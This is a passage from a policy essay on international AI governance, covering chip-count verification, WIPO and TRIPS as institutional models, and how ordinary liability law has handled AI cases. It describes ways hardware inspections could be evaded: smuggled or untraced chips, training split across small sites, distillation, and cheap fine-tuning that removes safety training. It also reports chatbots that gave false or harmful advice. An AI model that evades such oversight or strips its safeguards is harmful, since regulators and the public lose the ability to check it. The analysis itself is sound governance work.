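| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 320 | 3 |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 13 | 2 |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the run would need about 320 chips after two years instead of 3,600. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates even faster progress, which would bring the number down to nine.

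The estimates vary so much because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly. The table may also exaggerate the danger from small groups. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes in method account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more in larger training runs. Someone with a few hundred chips might therefore benefit much less than a large laboratory. Epoch AI's author takes this seriously but points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and that the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times as large.

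Even at the low estimates, AI auditors would face a problem that nuclear inspectors do not. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the tenfold rate, the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold would shrink to 80 grams in two years, and its instruments would have to become a hundred times as accurate. At the same rate, the secret run that took up a tenth of the large company's capacity would take up only a thousandth two years later.

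Undeclared sites would also become harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, which draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 has the sort of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The run in the example would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about 13 months at the threefold rate and after six months at the tenfold rate. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to spot smaller sites, but a government trying to hide one would make that harder.

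The newest models will probably remain visible to inspectors for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, a frontier run two years after the one in the example would be 25 times as large and need about 800,000 of the same chips. Inspectors could then detect the largest training runs but miss smaller ones that produce abilities that were at the frontier two years before. That would be good enough if only the most advanced models were dangerous, but if the danger starts at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a pathogen, inspection only delays the spread of that ability.

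Scher and colleagues accept this, so their treaty restricts research as well as chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a permitted training run of 10^24 FLOP could match today's 10^26 FLOP model in about four years. At ten times a year, it would take two. They would ban research that makes general models more capable, and check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think there are thousands or tens of thousands of these researchers. Enforcing the ban would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and, as Barnett points out, it might stop working once AI systems can do the research themselves.

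### Smuggled chips and scattered training

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. That would buy about 5,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. This is too few for the run in the example today, but it would be more than enough in two years, even at the threefold rate.

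Smuggling is only one reason chips are hard to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. If someone could bring a million H100s together, they would be enough for about 30 simultaneous runs like the one in the example.

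Tracking every new chip from the factory would at least stop the hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for some years because there are few factories and secret ones would be hard to build. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, is not a UN member and could not easily join a treaty, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Tracking would not cover chips that buyers had hidden before the treaty began, and better algorithms would make those chips more useful every year.

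Developers can also divide a training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors can confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre, and could then ignore sites too small for a large run. That approach fails if small sites can work together. Today, the run in the example would need about 2,000 groups of 16 chips. After two years it would need about 220 groups at the threefold rate, or 20 at the tenfold rate, and a determined government or company could manage that.

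Existing proposals only partly address training spread across many sites. Scher and colleagues' draft counts chips as one group if they work together over a network, wherever they are, and limits the memory of unmonitored groups to make large models harder to train on them. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic that scattered training produces, though a competent adversary might disguise it. He reports that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing better methods for this kind of training.

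### Models that already exist

Chip inspections work best before a model exists. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies of the weights during ordinary training. A government that deleted a dangerous model would therefore have no way to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. Proving that a nuclear warhead has been dismantled is much easier, because inspectors can watch it being taken apart.

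Once a developer has published a model's weights, the treaty cannot recall them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models but ban further training of them above 10^23 FLOP. That limit would stop large improvements, but not the cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's safety restrictions. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

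Gomes opposes a ban on open weights, because countries with few chips of their own depend on open models and a ban might push users towards unsupervised suppliers. He would put the safeguards into the chips instead, so that weights could circulate while the hardware recorded or limited what people did with them. This might work in new data centres, but people already run small models on ordinary computers, and he acknowledges that older hardware without such features would be a problem for some time.

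Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, is another way around a compute limit. Epoch AI's author gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities for 3 per cent of its training compute. At the same ratio, a run of 10^26 FLOP would shrink to 3 × 10^24 and need fewer than 1,000 chips for 90 days. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so this only illustrates how large the saving could be. A company that keeps its model's weights secret can look for customers who collect its outputs in bulk and cut them off, but chip inspectors would probably see only a modest training run.

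Some models become more capable when they use more compute to work on a problem, even without further training. Barnett replies that if dangerous results take a great deal of compute, they may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. This now looks doubtful for hacking, because GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the UK AI Security Institute's test network cost so little that someone with its weights would not need a data centre large enough for inspectors to monitor. Scher and colleagues' plan to let people run existing models freely was also easier to defend in 2025, before models could carry out such attacks.

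### Secrets, and what a certificate would mean

Companies and armed forces would resist inspections that exposed their work. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that developers give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to each version of a model. The commitment is a kind of fingerprint calculated from the model's file. Nobody can rebuild the model from it, but if the developer later shows inspectors a different file, the fingerprints will not match. Krawec would also keep hardware lists confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

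Scher and colleagues ask for much more, including that developers report all their training code and data before a monitored run. Inspectors could examine these only under supervision and could not take storage devices away, but they would see the methods that companies most want to keep from competitors. Military data centres would be even harder to inspect. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. However, an inspector who counts warheads learns much less about how to build them than an AI inspector would learn from training code about how to build a model.

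Experts still disagree about whether verification is practical. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban was technically almost impossible, because the most advanced work is secret and AI has so many users and uses. The number of users is a good argument against inspecting how people use AI, but it matters less for training runs that need tens of thousands of chips. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also considers some agreements workable, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

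With good access, inspectors could verify how many chips a declared data centre has, whether any have been removed, and probably whether the company has used the chips for a large undeclared training run. They could say with fair confidence that a country has no undeclared site with 100,000 chips, but they could not rule out one with 1,000. They could not verify that a model is safe, that nobody has copied its weights, or that a company will keep its safeguards on.

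Such a certificate could still be useful to governments that mainly fear each other's largest projects, and only two governments would have to agree at first. Gomes cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China about 15 per cent. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks.

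## The World Intellectual Property Organization as a model

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) administers more than two dozen treaties on intellectual property, the legal rights people hold in inventions, brands and creative works. Nearly every country belongs to it, including the United States, China, Iran and North Korea. WIPO cannot grant a patent, punish a counterfeiter or overrule a judge; its member states do those things under their own laws. It also has no inspectors, whereas rival governments would have to admit inspectors to their data centres to check each other's AI chips.

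### Common minimums and equal treatment

States agreed on the Paris Convention for patents and trademarks in 1883 and the Berne Convention for copyright in 1886, long before WIPO existed. According to *The Future Design of Intellectual Property Provisions in Preferential Trade Agreements*, a joint office in Bern served the early treaties from 1893 until WIPO replaced it in 1970.

The Berne Convention is an example of how such treaties work. WIPO's *Summary of the Berne Convention* explains its rule of national treatment, under which each member gives foreign works the same protection as those of its own citizens. A French court therefore applies French copyright law to a Kenyan novel. This rule alone would let a country give foreign authors no protection if it gave its own authors none. So the convention also sets a minimum, which for most works includes copyright until 50 years after the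 author's death.

Copyright arises as soon as an author writes a book. Patents and most trademarks require an application, and WIPO's main work is to let people file one application for many countries.

### One patent application

Suppose an engineer in Nairobi invents a cheap solar water pump and wants to sell it abroad. She could file separately in each country within a year of her first application. The Patent Cooperation Treaty, which has 159 member states, lets her file a single international application instead. WIPO's *Protecting your Inventions Abroad* gives roughly this timetable.

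| Months after first filing | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She applies in Kenya | The Kenyan office records the date |
| 12 | She files one international application in one language | The office that receives it checks the form |
| About 16 | Searchers list earlier inventions and give an opinion | One of about two dozen approved patent offices |
| 18 | The application becomes public | WIPO publishes it |
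| 30 | She picks countries and pays for local fees and translations | The engineer |
| After 30 | Each country grants or refuses a patent | National or regional patent offices |
| After grant | Disputes over copying and validity | National courts |

The searchers' opinion is the closest thing to an international verdict, but it is not binding. If they find an old Japanese pump that works the same way, the engineer can narrow her claims, or withdraw in time to keep the design secret. If she goes ahead in India, Germany and the United States, she might get a patent in India, get a narrower one in Germany and be refused one in the United States. An Indian court could later cancel the Indian patent without affecting the German one. Anyone may make the pump in Brazil, where she did not apply. If a factory in Pune copies it, she has to find out for herself and sue in India.

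Under WIPO's trademark system, the owner names the countries where it wants protection, and the mark is protected in each one unless that country refuses within 12 or 18 months. A patent, by contrast, takes effect only if a patent office grants it.

The filing fee for the pump would normally be 1,330 Swiss francs, although individuals from many developing countries get 90 per cent off. WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* puts income for the two years at 945 million francs, 96 per cent of it from fees such as this and only 35.2 million from member states' contributions. WIPO forecasts that 560,100 international patent applications will bring in 717.7 million francs, or about 1,280 each. WIPO would therefore lose little income if a government stopped paying its dues, whereas the IAEA depends on its members' money.

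WIPO also settles disputes about internet domain names, and it needs no treaty to do so. Anyone who buys a .com name agrees, in the contract with the registrar that sells it, to a dispute procedure set up by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names. A trademark owner must show in a complaint that the name is confusingly similar to the mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. One or three private experts decide the case on written evidence. They can order the name cancelled or transferred but cannot award damages. The registrar carries out the order unless the holder goes to court within ten business days.

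In *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World*, the law professor Frederick Abbott (2025) calls these panels' record excellent. He has sat on them for 25 years, so he is not a neutral judge. But he argues plausibly that they succeed because WIPO publishes summaries of past decisions, and panellists from very different legal systems know they should explain any departure from them.

### Trade penalties and the TRIPS agreement

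A state could break the older treaties with little consequence. Other states could usually take it to the International Court of Justice, but according to Abbott none ever did. The treaties also had large gaps. The Paris Convention let each country decide what to patent. India, for example, patented ways of making a medicine but not the medicine itself, so Indian companies could sell copies of foreign drugs if they found another way to make them.

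Drug companies and other owners of intellectual property wanted both problems fixed, and rich countries took the matter to the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1994 the talks produced the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). It requires every WTO member to offer patents of at least 20 years in all fields of technology, including medicines, and to give owners effective ways to enforce their rights at home. A government that thinks another has fallen short can complain to the WTO. If it wins and the other country does not comply, it may raise tariffs on that country's goods, including goods unrelated to the dispute, such as sugar or shirts.

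The penalties worked best against countries that needed the other side's market. In 1997 India lost a case brought by the United States, the first TRIPS case to reach a ruling, and it amended its patent law two years later. In 2000 the United States lost a case to the European Union over a law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying for it. The United States paid European musicians' organisations $3.3 million to cover three years and never changed the law.

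Poorer countries had resisted TRIPS because they owned few patents and would pay more in royalties than they received. HIV medicines illustrated the problem. In 2000 a year's treatment with patented drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient, and in 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered copies for $350. TRIPS would oblige India to patent new medicines from 2005, which threatened the supply of cheap copies to countries with no drug industry of their own. In November 2001 WTO members declared that governments may license production of a patented medicine without the owner's consent. The least developed countries are exempt from most of the agreement until 2034. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, a strong supporter of free trade, objected to TRIPS on principle because he thought an agreement to collect royalties did not belong in an organisation for removing trade barriers.

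The WTO's courts have since lost much of their force. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear appeals. A state that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. Saudi Arabia did so in 2020, after a panel ruled against it over the piracy of Qatari sports broadcasts. The EU, China and others, but not the United States, have set up a substitute appeal procedure among themselves. In July 2025 its arbitrators found against China over court orders that barred patent owners from suing in other countries. The October 2025 trade agreement between the United States and Malaysia has no tribunal, and leaves a dissatisfied party to act under its own law or to withdraw on 180 days' notice.

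Abbott argues that the rules of TRIPS will survive even if the WTO does not. Countries have written them into their own patent and copyright laws, which are laborious to change, and have copied them into other trade agreements. Legislatures are still active in this area. WTO members reported 116 intellectual property laws and regulations in 2024 alone, though these may not all meet the TRIPS minimum. Abbott also imagines the United States cancelling Chinese companies' patents on grounds of national security. Still, an Indian judge can go on applying Indian patent law even if the WTO cannot hear appeals. Nuclear inspection, by contrast, depends on countries cooperating with an international agency, and the IAEA soon lost track of Iran's uranium after Iran stopped cooperating in 2025.

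### What WIPO itself does about AI

WIPO has an AI programme, but it has little to do with using the organisation as a model for AI regulation. The programme covers how AI affects intellectual property, for example whether an AI system can count as an inventor, and does not address AI safety.

The newest part is an exchange that WIPO launched on 17 March 2026 for technical experts from AI companies, rights holders, universities and civil society. They discuss tools such as watermarks that identify AI-generated material and digital identifiers that link a song to its owner. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange* states that the exchange sets no policy or legal standards. The experts meet in private, and governments can follow the work and comment through a yearly public meeting.

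Legal questions go to WIPO's standing committees and to a new annual forum, which first met on 9 and 10 November. According to Xinhua, WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, asked the forum what intellectual property should protect in the age of AI, how the system could adapt faster, and how creators, developers and the public could agree on workable licences and payment. Meanwhile, national courts are deciding the copyright suits against AI companies.

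*From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure*, a commentary on WIPO's plans, points out that the experts started work months before governments met to discuss the programme as a whole. It asks whether technical choices about identifiers and metadata will limit what governments can decide later. That could happen if most software relied on one system of labels, but so far the exchange has produced nothing that anyone has to use.

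WIPO is unlikely to take on AI safety. *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* reports that in negotiations over the organisation's current budget, the United States tried to remove every reference to the UN's development goals to keep WIPO limited to intellectual property. The majority kept the references, but a government that objects to them would be unlikely to welcome a department for dangerous AI models.

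### The same pattern applied to AI

Hardly anyone proposes WIPO by name as a model for governing AI. Hatz lists the precedents that researchers use, including aviation, climate science, particle physics, health partnerships and financial standard-setters, but not WIPO. *International AI Institutions*, the survey by Maas and Villalobos, gives a dozen precedents for coordinating national regulation and also omits WIPO. The World Internet Conference mentions intellectual property only as one of the subjects the WTO handles.

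Gagliani (2021), in *Techno-Economic Governance in the 21st Century*, comes closest to proposing WIPO as a model. He wants strict coordination between WIPO and the WTO to produce a framework for AI, since WIPO deals with who owns the technology and the WTO with how it and its data cross borders. He also notes that WIPO has traditionally given companies and civil society more of a voice than the WTO. But he treats WIPO as a place to negotiate some of the rules, not as a design for a new body. What follows is therefore mostly a reconstruction from proposals that other people made separately.

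An AI treaty would first need to define "frontier model" and "serious incident", just as TRIPS supplied an agreed definition of a trademark, which the older treaties lacked. The World Internet Conference reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, based on data from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports. The rise probably reflects both wider use of AI and greater press interest, but nobody can separate the two effects without a fixed definition of an incident and a duty to report.

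A registry would come next. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) proposed a body that would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems. They thought governments could agree to this straight away, and that serious regulation would be impossible without it. A register of models might record the developer, the release date, the test results and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so that a court could establish which version had caused an injury.

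Inventors register because they get something in return, whereas a developer that reports an incident gets bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, so national law would have to require reporting. WIPO's funding would also be hard to copy, because WIPO spreads its costs over about 280,000 patent applications a year. If an AI registry cost 50 million francs a year and charged only the makers of 50 leading models, the fee would average a million francs per model. The leading companies could afford that, but the registry would then depend on a handful of firms whose interests it might need to oppose.

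Developers would gain more from mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's tests. Suppose a company wants to sell a program that reads medical scans in 20 countries, and a full test costs $500,000. Separate tests would cost $10 million. If one approved laboratory did the full test and each country spent $50,000 checking the result for its own hospitals, the total would be $1.5 million. Countries without laboratories would also benefit. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* suggests that an international body could tell them which tools have already passed testing and certification elsewhere.

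Some of the law for this already exists in the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade. It requires members to accept foreign test results where possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is as reliable as their own. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) applies the agreement to AI.

It is hard to decide how much weight countries should give a foreign test. If they accepted it automatically, as a trademark takes effect in any country that does not refuse it in time, developers would look for the most lenient laboratory, and somebody would have to audit the laboratories. The patent system largely avoids this problem because the international searchers' opinion is only advisory. A lenient search does little for the engineer if the American office then does its own examination. This may also be why the patent offices of the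 United States, China and Russia can all serve as international searchers. Rival powers would accept an advisory test more easily, but it would save developers less money.

Testing a frontier model is also harder than searching old patents, most of which anyone can read. The laboratory would need access to the model, and its results would depend on how much compute it used. The patent timetable would be too slow, because if open-weight models stay only months behind the frontier, they would match the model under review well before month 30.

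Disputes could follow either of the procedures used for intellectual property. The WTO's is the obvious one to copy for disputes between governments, but its record suggests that a small country would get little redress from the United States or China. Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* argues that bilateral trade agreements may become the main way to make international AI rules. TRIPS standards have also spread through such agreements, though the parties may leave out the tribunal, as they did in the Malaysian agreement.

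The domain-name system is a more promising model for disputes between private parties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that Trager and colleagues, who want to certify countries and restrict trade with uncertified ones, also cite ICANN as an example of international rules without a treaty. A platform that hosts AI models could require anyone who uploads one to accept an outside panel's decision on disputes such as a claim that the weights were stolen. The panel could have the model taken down within weeks, but it could do nothing about copies already downloaded or platforms that had not signed up.

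### An agency that works through national law

Governments that copied WIPO could combine a new international organisation with ordinary law. If an American company sold the hiring filter from the earlier example to an employer in Nairobi, a Kenyan court would decide, under Kenyan discrimination law, whether the employer had treated a rejected applicant unfairly. The organisation would supply a test report in a standard form, perhaps from a laboratory in Singapore, and a registry entry identifying the version of the program. The treaty might also set a minimum rule that every member's courts can order a developer to hand over such records, and a national treatment rule that would let the Kenyan applicant sue in America on the same terms as an American. The standard-setting body that Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed is broadly similar.

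Poorer countries would have reason to be wary. Governments with large AI industries would probably write most of the minimum rules, as governments with large drug industries did for TRIPS, and the cost of compliance might keep newcomers out. The rules would also be hard to revise once countries had written them into national law. That difficulty has kept TRIPS in force, but it would be a serious fault in a treaty that defined frontier models by an amount of compute. WIPO's own negotiations are also slow, and the two treaties it concluded in 2024 each took roughly two decades or more.

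The WIPO model also relies on someone having a reason to complain. Patent owners watch for copies and pay their own lawyers, which is a large part of why WIPO can do without inspectors. People harmed by AI may not know they have grounds to complain, though registries and test reports would help. If dangerous work has not yet hurt anyone, there may be no one to complain. A government training a model in secret would file no application, and the first outsiders harmed by it might be unable to sue.

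## Ordinary law applied to AI

In the mid-1990s Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, told a conference on internet law that the field made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Courts hear many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but he argued that lawyers will understand those cases better if they study contracts and injuries in general. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, also warned that lawyers' predictions about technology are very likely to be wrong, so a law tailored to today's machines will soon fit badly. He recommended developing sound general rules and applying them to computer networks.

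He did not think existing law was good enough, since courts still could not agree on when a researcher may photocopy an article. He wanted clearer copyright rules, and property rights in internet addresses, because pranksters were registering names like clinton96.org. The domain-name procedure that WIPO helps to run later gave trademark owners much of what he asked for. The procedure applies principles older than the internet, but ICANN had to write special rules to make them work online.

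Lessig (1999) replied in *The Law of the Horse* that lawyers could learn something general from the internet. He argued that law, social norms, prices and architecture, by which he meant physical or technical surroundings, all constrain behaviour. A law against selling pornography to children has less effect online because a website, unlike a shopkeeper, cannot tell that a customer is a child unless somebody designs a way to check. Lessig pointed out that people write the code and can change it, and that governments can push them to, so a legislature can regulate the design instead of raising the penalty.

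Easterbrook predicted that China would have to accept the international consensus on free communication if it wanted access to the rest of the network. China built a national system of filters instead. This supports Easterbrook's own warning that lawyers' predictions are unreliable, as well as Lessig's claim that a government can change the code.

Lawyers are now having the same argument about AI. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, holds that the common law, which judges build up case by case, can already deal with AI because "fraud is still fraud". He argues that new technology brings wonder, then fear, then hasty statutes, which large companies shape to suit themselves and agencies find too laborious to update. He notes that Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, left Mississippi after the state required social networks to check users' ages. But many of his historical examples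 are media, such as novels, comic books, radio and video games, which people probably feared too much. Cars, medicines and airliners also got laws of their own, and few people would now abolish driving tests or drug trials. Dickinson accepts some new legislation, if it is rare, modest and general.

In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) agree only partly with Easterbrook. They want rules on uses and effects because one generative model can write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which carry quite different risks. These uses share only technical features, such as the compute behind the model, and they expect rules based on those features to be broad but shallow. They still think generative AI will need some new policies. Their argument, like the toolkit argument, is weaker for an ability such as attacking networks.

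### Five kinds of claim

Courts have now handled enough cases to give a partial answer to how far general rules apply to AI, a question neither side can settle by argument. The table is simplified, since details differ between countries.

| Law | Who usually sues | What they must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person | The defendant owed them care, was careless, and so caused a loss | Compensation |
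| Product liability | The injured person | A defect in a product caused the injury, often whether or not the maker was careless | Compensation |
| Consumer protection | A regulator or state attorney general, sometimes a customer | The business misled customers or treated them unfairly | Refunds, penalties, an order to stop |
| Discrimination | The person turned down, or a public agency | Worse treatment because of a trait such as age or race, or a practice that hits one group harder without good reason | Compensation, a changed practice |
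| Copyright | The copyright owner | The defendant copied the work without permission or a legal excuse | Damages, destruction of copies |

The best-known negligence case is a small claim against Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about fares for a trip after his grandmother's death. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Moffatt did not have to explain why the chatbot was wrong. The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its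 website was accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on it.

Applying product liability to AI raises the question of whether software is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbots of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Lessig's point about children online thus became a claim about a design defect. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families for undisclosed sums, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

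In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system. The driver was using Autopilot when he reached for his phone, and the car killed a young woman and badly injured her companion. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's share to about $243 million. Tesla contested the verdict. The case shows that a court can divide blame between an AI product's manufacturer and its user, whereas people arguing about whether AI is dangerous in itself sometimes blame only the tool or only the user.

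The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used consumer law against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence.

Discrimination law worked quickly in one unusually simple case. Someone applied twice to the tutoring company iTutorGroup, changing only the date of birth, and got an interview only with the later date. The federal employment agency found that the software automatically rejected women of 55 and over and men of 60 and over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, shared among more than 200 applicants. Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which sells recruitment software to many employers, is much harder. Workday told the court that employers had turned down 1.1 billion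 applications through its software in the period at issue. In 2024 a federal judge in California accepted that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join Mobley's age claim. She did not decide at that stage whether the software discriminated.

The largest sum comes from a copyright case. A group of authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an American exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. American law sets damages between $750 and $150,000 per work, so a jury could have awarded from about $360 million to $72 billion for the roughly 480,000 works in the case. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated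 files. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same San Francisco court, ruled for Meta on the facts of its case but wrote that training without permission would often be illegal. Dickinson's method of building up law from cases can leave companies and authors unsure for years about what is legal.

None of these claims relied on a statute about AI. Copyright claims produced by far the most money because owners can list the works a company copied, and the law provides damages for each one. In most of the other cases, outsiders could easily see the error, but that will not always be true.

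### Proof, and Europe's answer to it

A lawyer who suspects that a brake is defective can ask an engineer to test it again. Wang and colleagues explain that a system trained for one task can be tested similarly, because different testers who put in the same data should get the same result. They add that a generative model may behave very differently on tasks that look similar, depending on how the request is worded and on later adjustments. The developer may also have changed or withdrawn the model before the trial.

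Even a full record of a conversation may not show what caused an injury. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, say that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI answered in court that he had misused the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides relied largely on the same messages. Jurors would have to judge what he would have done without the chatbot, which they could not learn from the model's weights.

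The European Union has tried to ease the burden of proof through its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that go on sale after that date, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. It counts software, including AI, as a product. It also no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability at 70 million euros.

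Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses a program that marks possible tumours on scans, and the program misses one it should have found. The patient must first give the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, possibly one from the EU's AI Act. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

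The patient must still have suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers, which includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt or the applicants to iTutorGroup. Only people can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. A volunteer who publishes a free open-source model outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds the model into its own product is not. Makers can also usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. AI developers are likely to rely on that defence, since they often say they cannot predict what a new model will do.

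A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Negligence claims, including many that involve only financial loss, therefore still depend on 27 sets of national rules.

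Older law has some remedies for opacity. In 1989 the EU's highest court considered a Danish company, Danfoss, whose pay system was so obscure that women could not tell why they earned less on average than men. The court ruled that in such a case the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a hiring program without mentioning AI. The case supports Easterbrook's view that general law can handle new technology, but a worker still needs the average figures before she can rely on the ruling.

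### Harms spread thinly, and the states' suits against OpenAI

If a faulty chatbot costs ten million customers 50 cents each, the total loss is $5 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over 50 cents. Class actions help by combining the claims, but in American federal courts each member still has to show a concrete injury before a judge can award them damages. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, regard this as a significant barrier in AI cases, where harm may be indirect or show up only in the aggregate.

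The rule excluded most of the people affected by an earlier software error. The credit agency TransUnion compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly flagged many as possible matches, including 8,185 people who were later part of a class action. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could recover damages. The other 6,332 had the same false entry on file, but the Court held that it had not harmed them.

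Public agencies do not need an injured plaintiff and can demand documents before anybody sues, but they depend on politics. Sharma and Rozenshtein warned in 2024 that a new administration could change an agency's priorities, and this soon happened at the FTC. In 2024 the FTC barred the company Rytr from selling a tool that could write fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, citing the administration's AI policy.

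American states have been more active. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. On 14 October eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits.

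According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. A deception charge avoids much of the difficulty over causation, because a state can generally win by proving that a company misled people, without proving that the product caused a particular death. It also limits what the states can punish, because a company that had described its chatbot's dangers accurately would have a better defense, even if the chatbot were just as dangerous.

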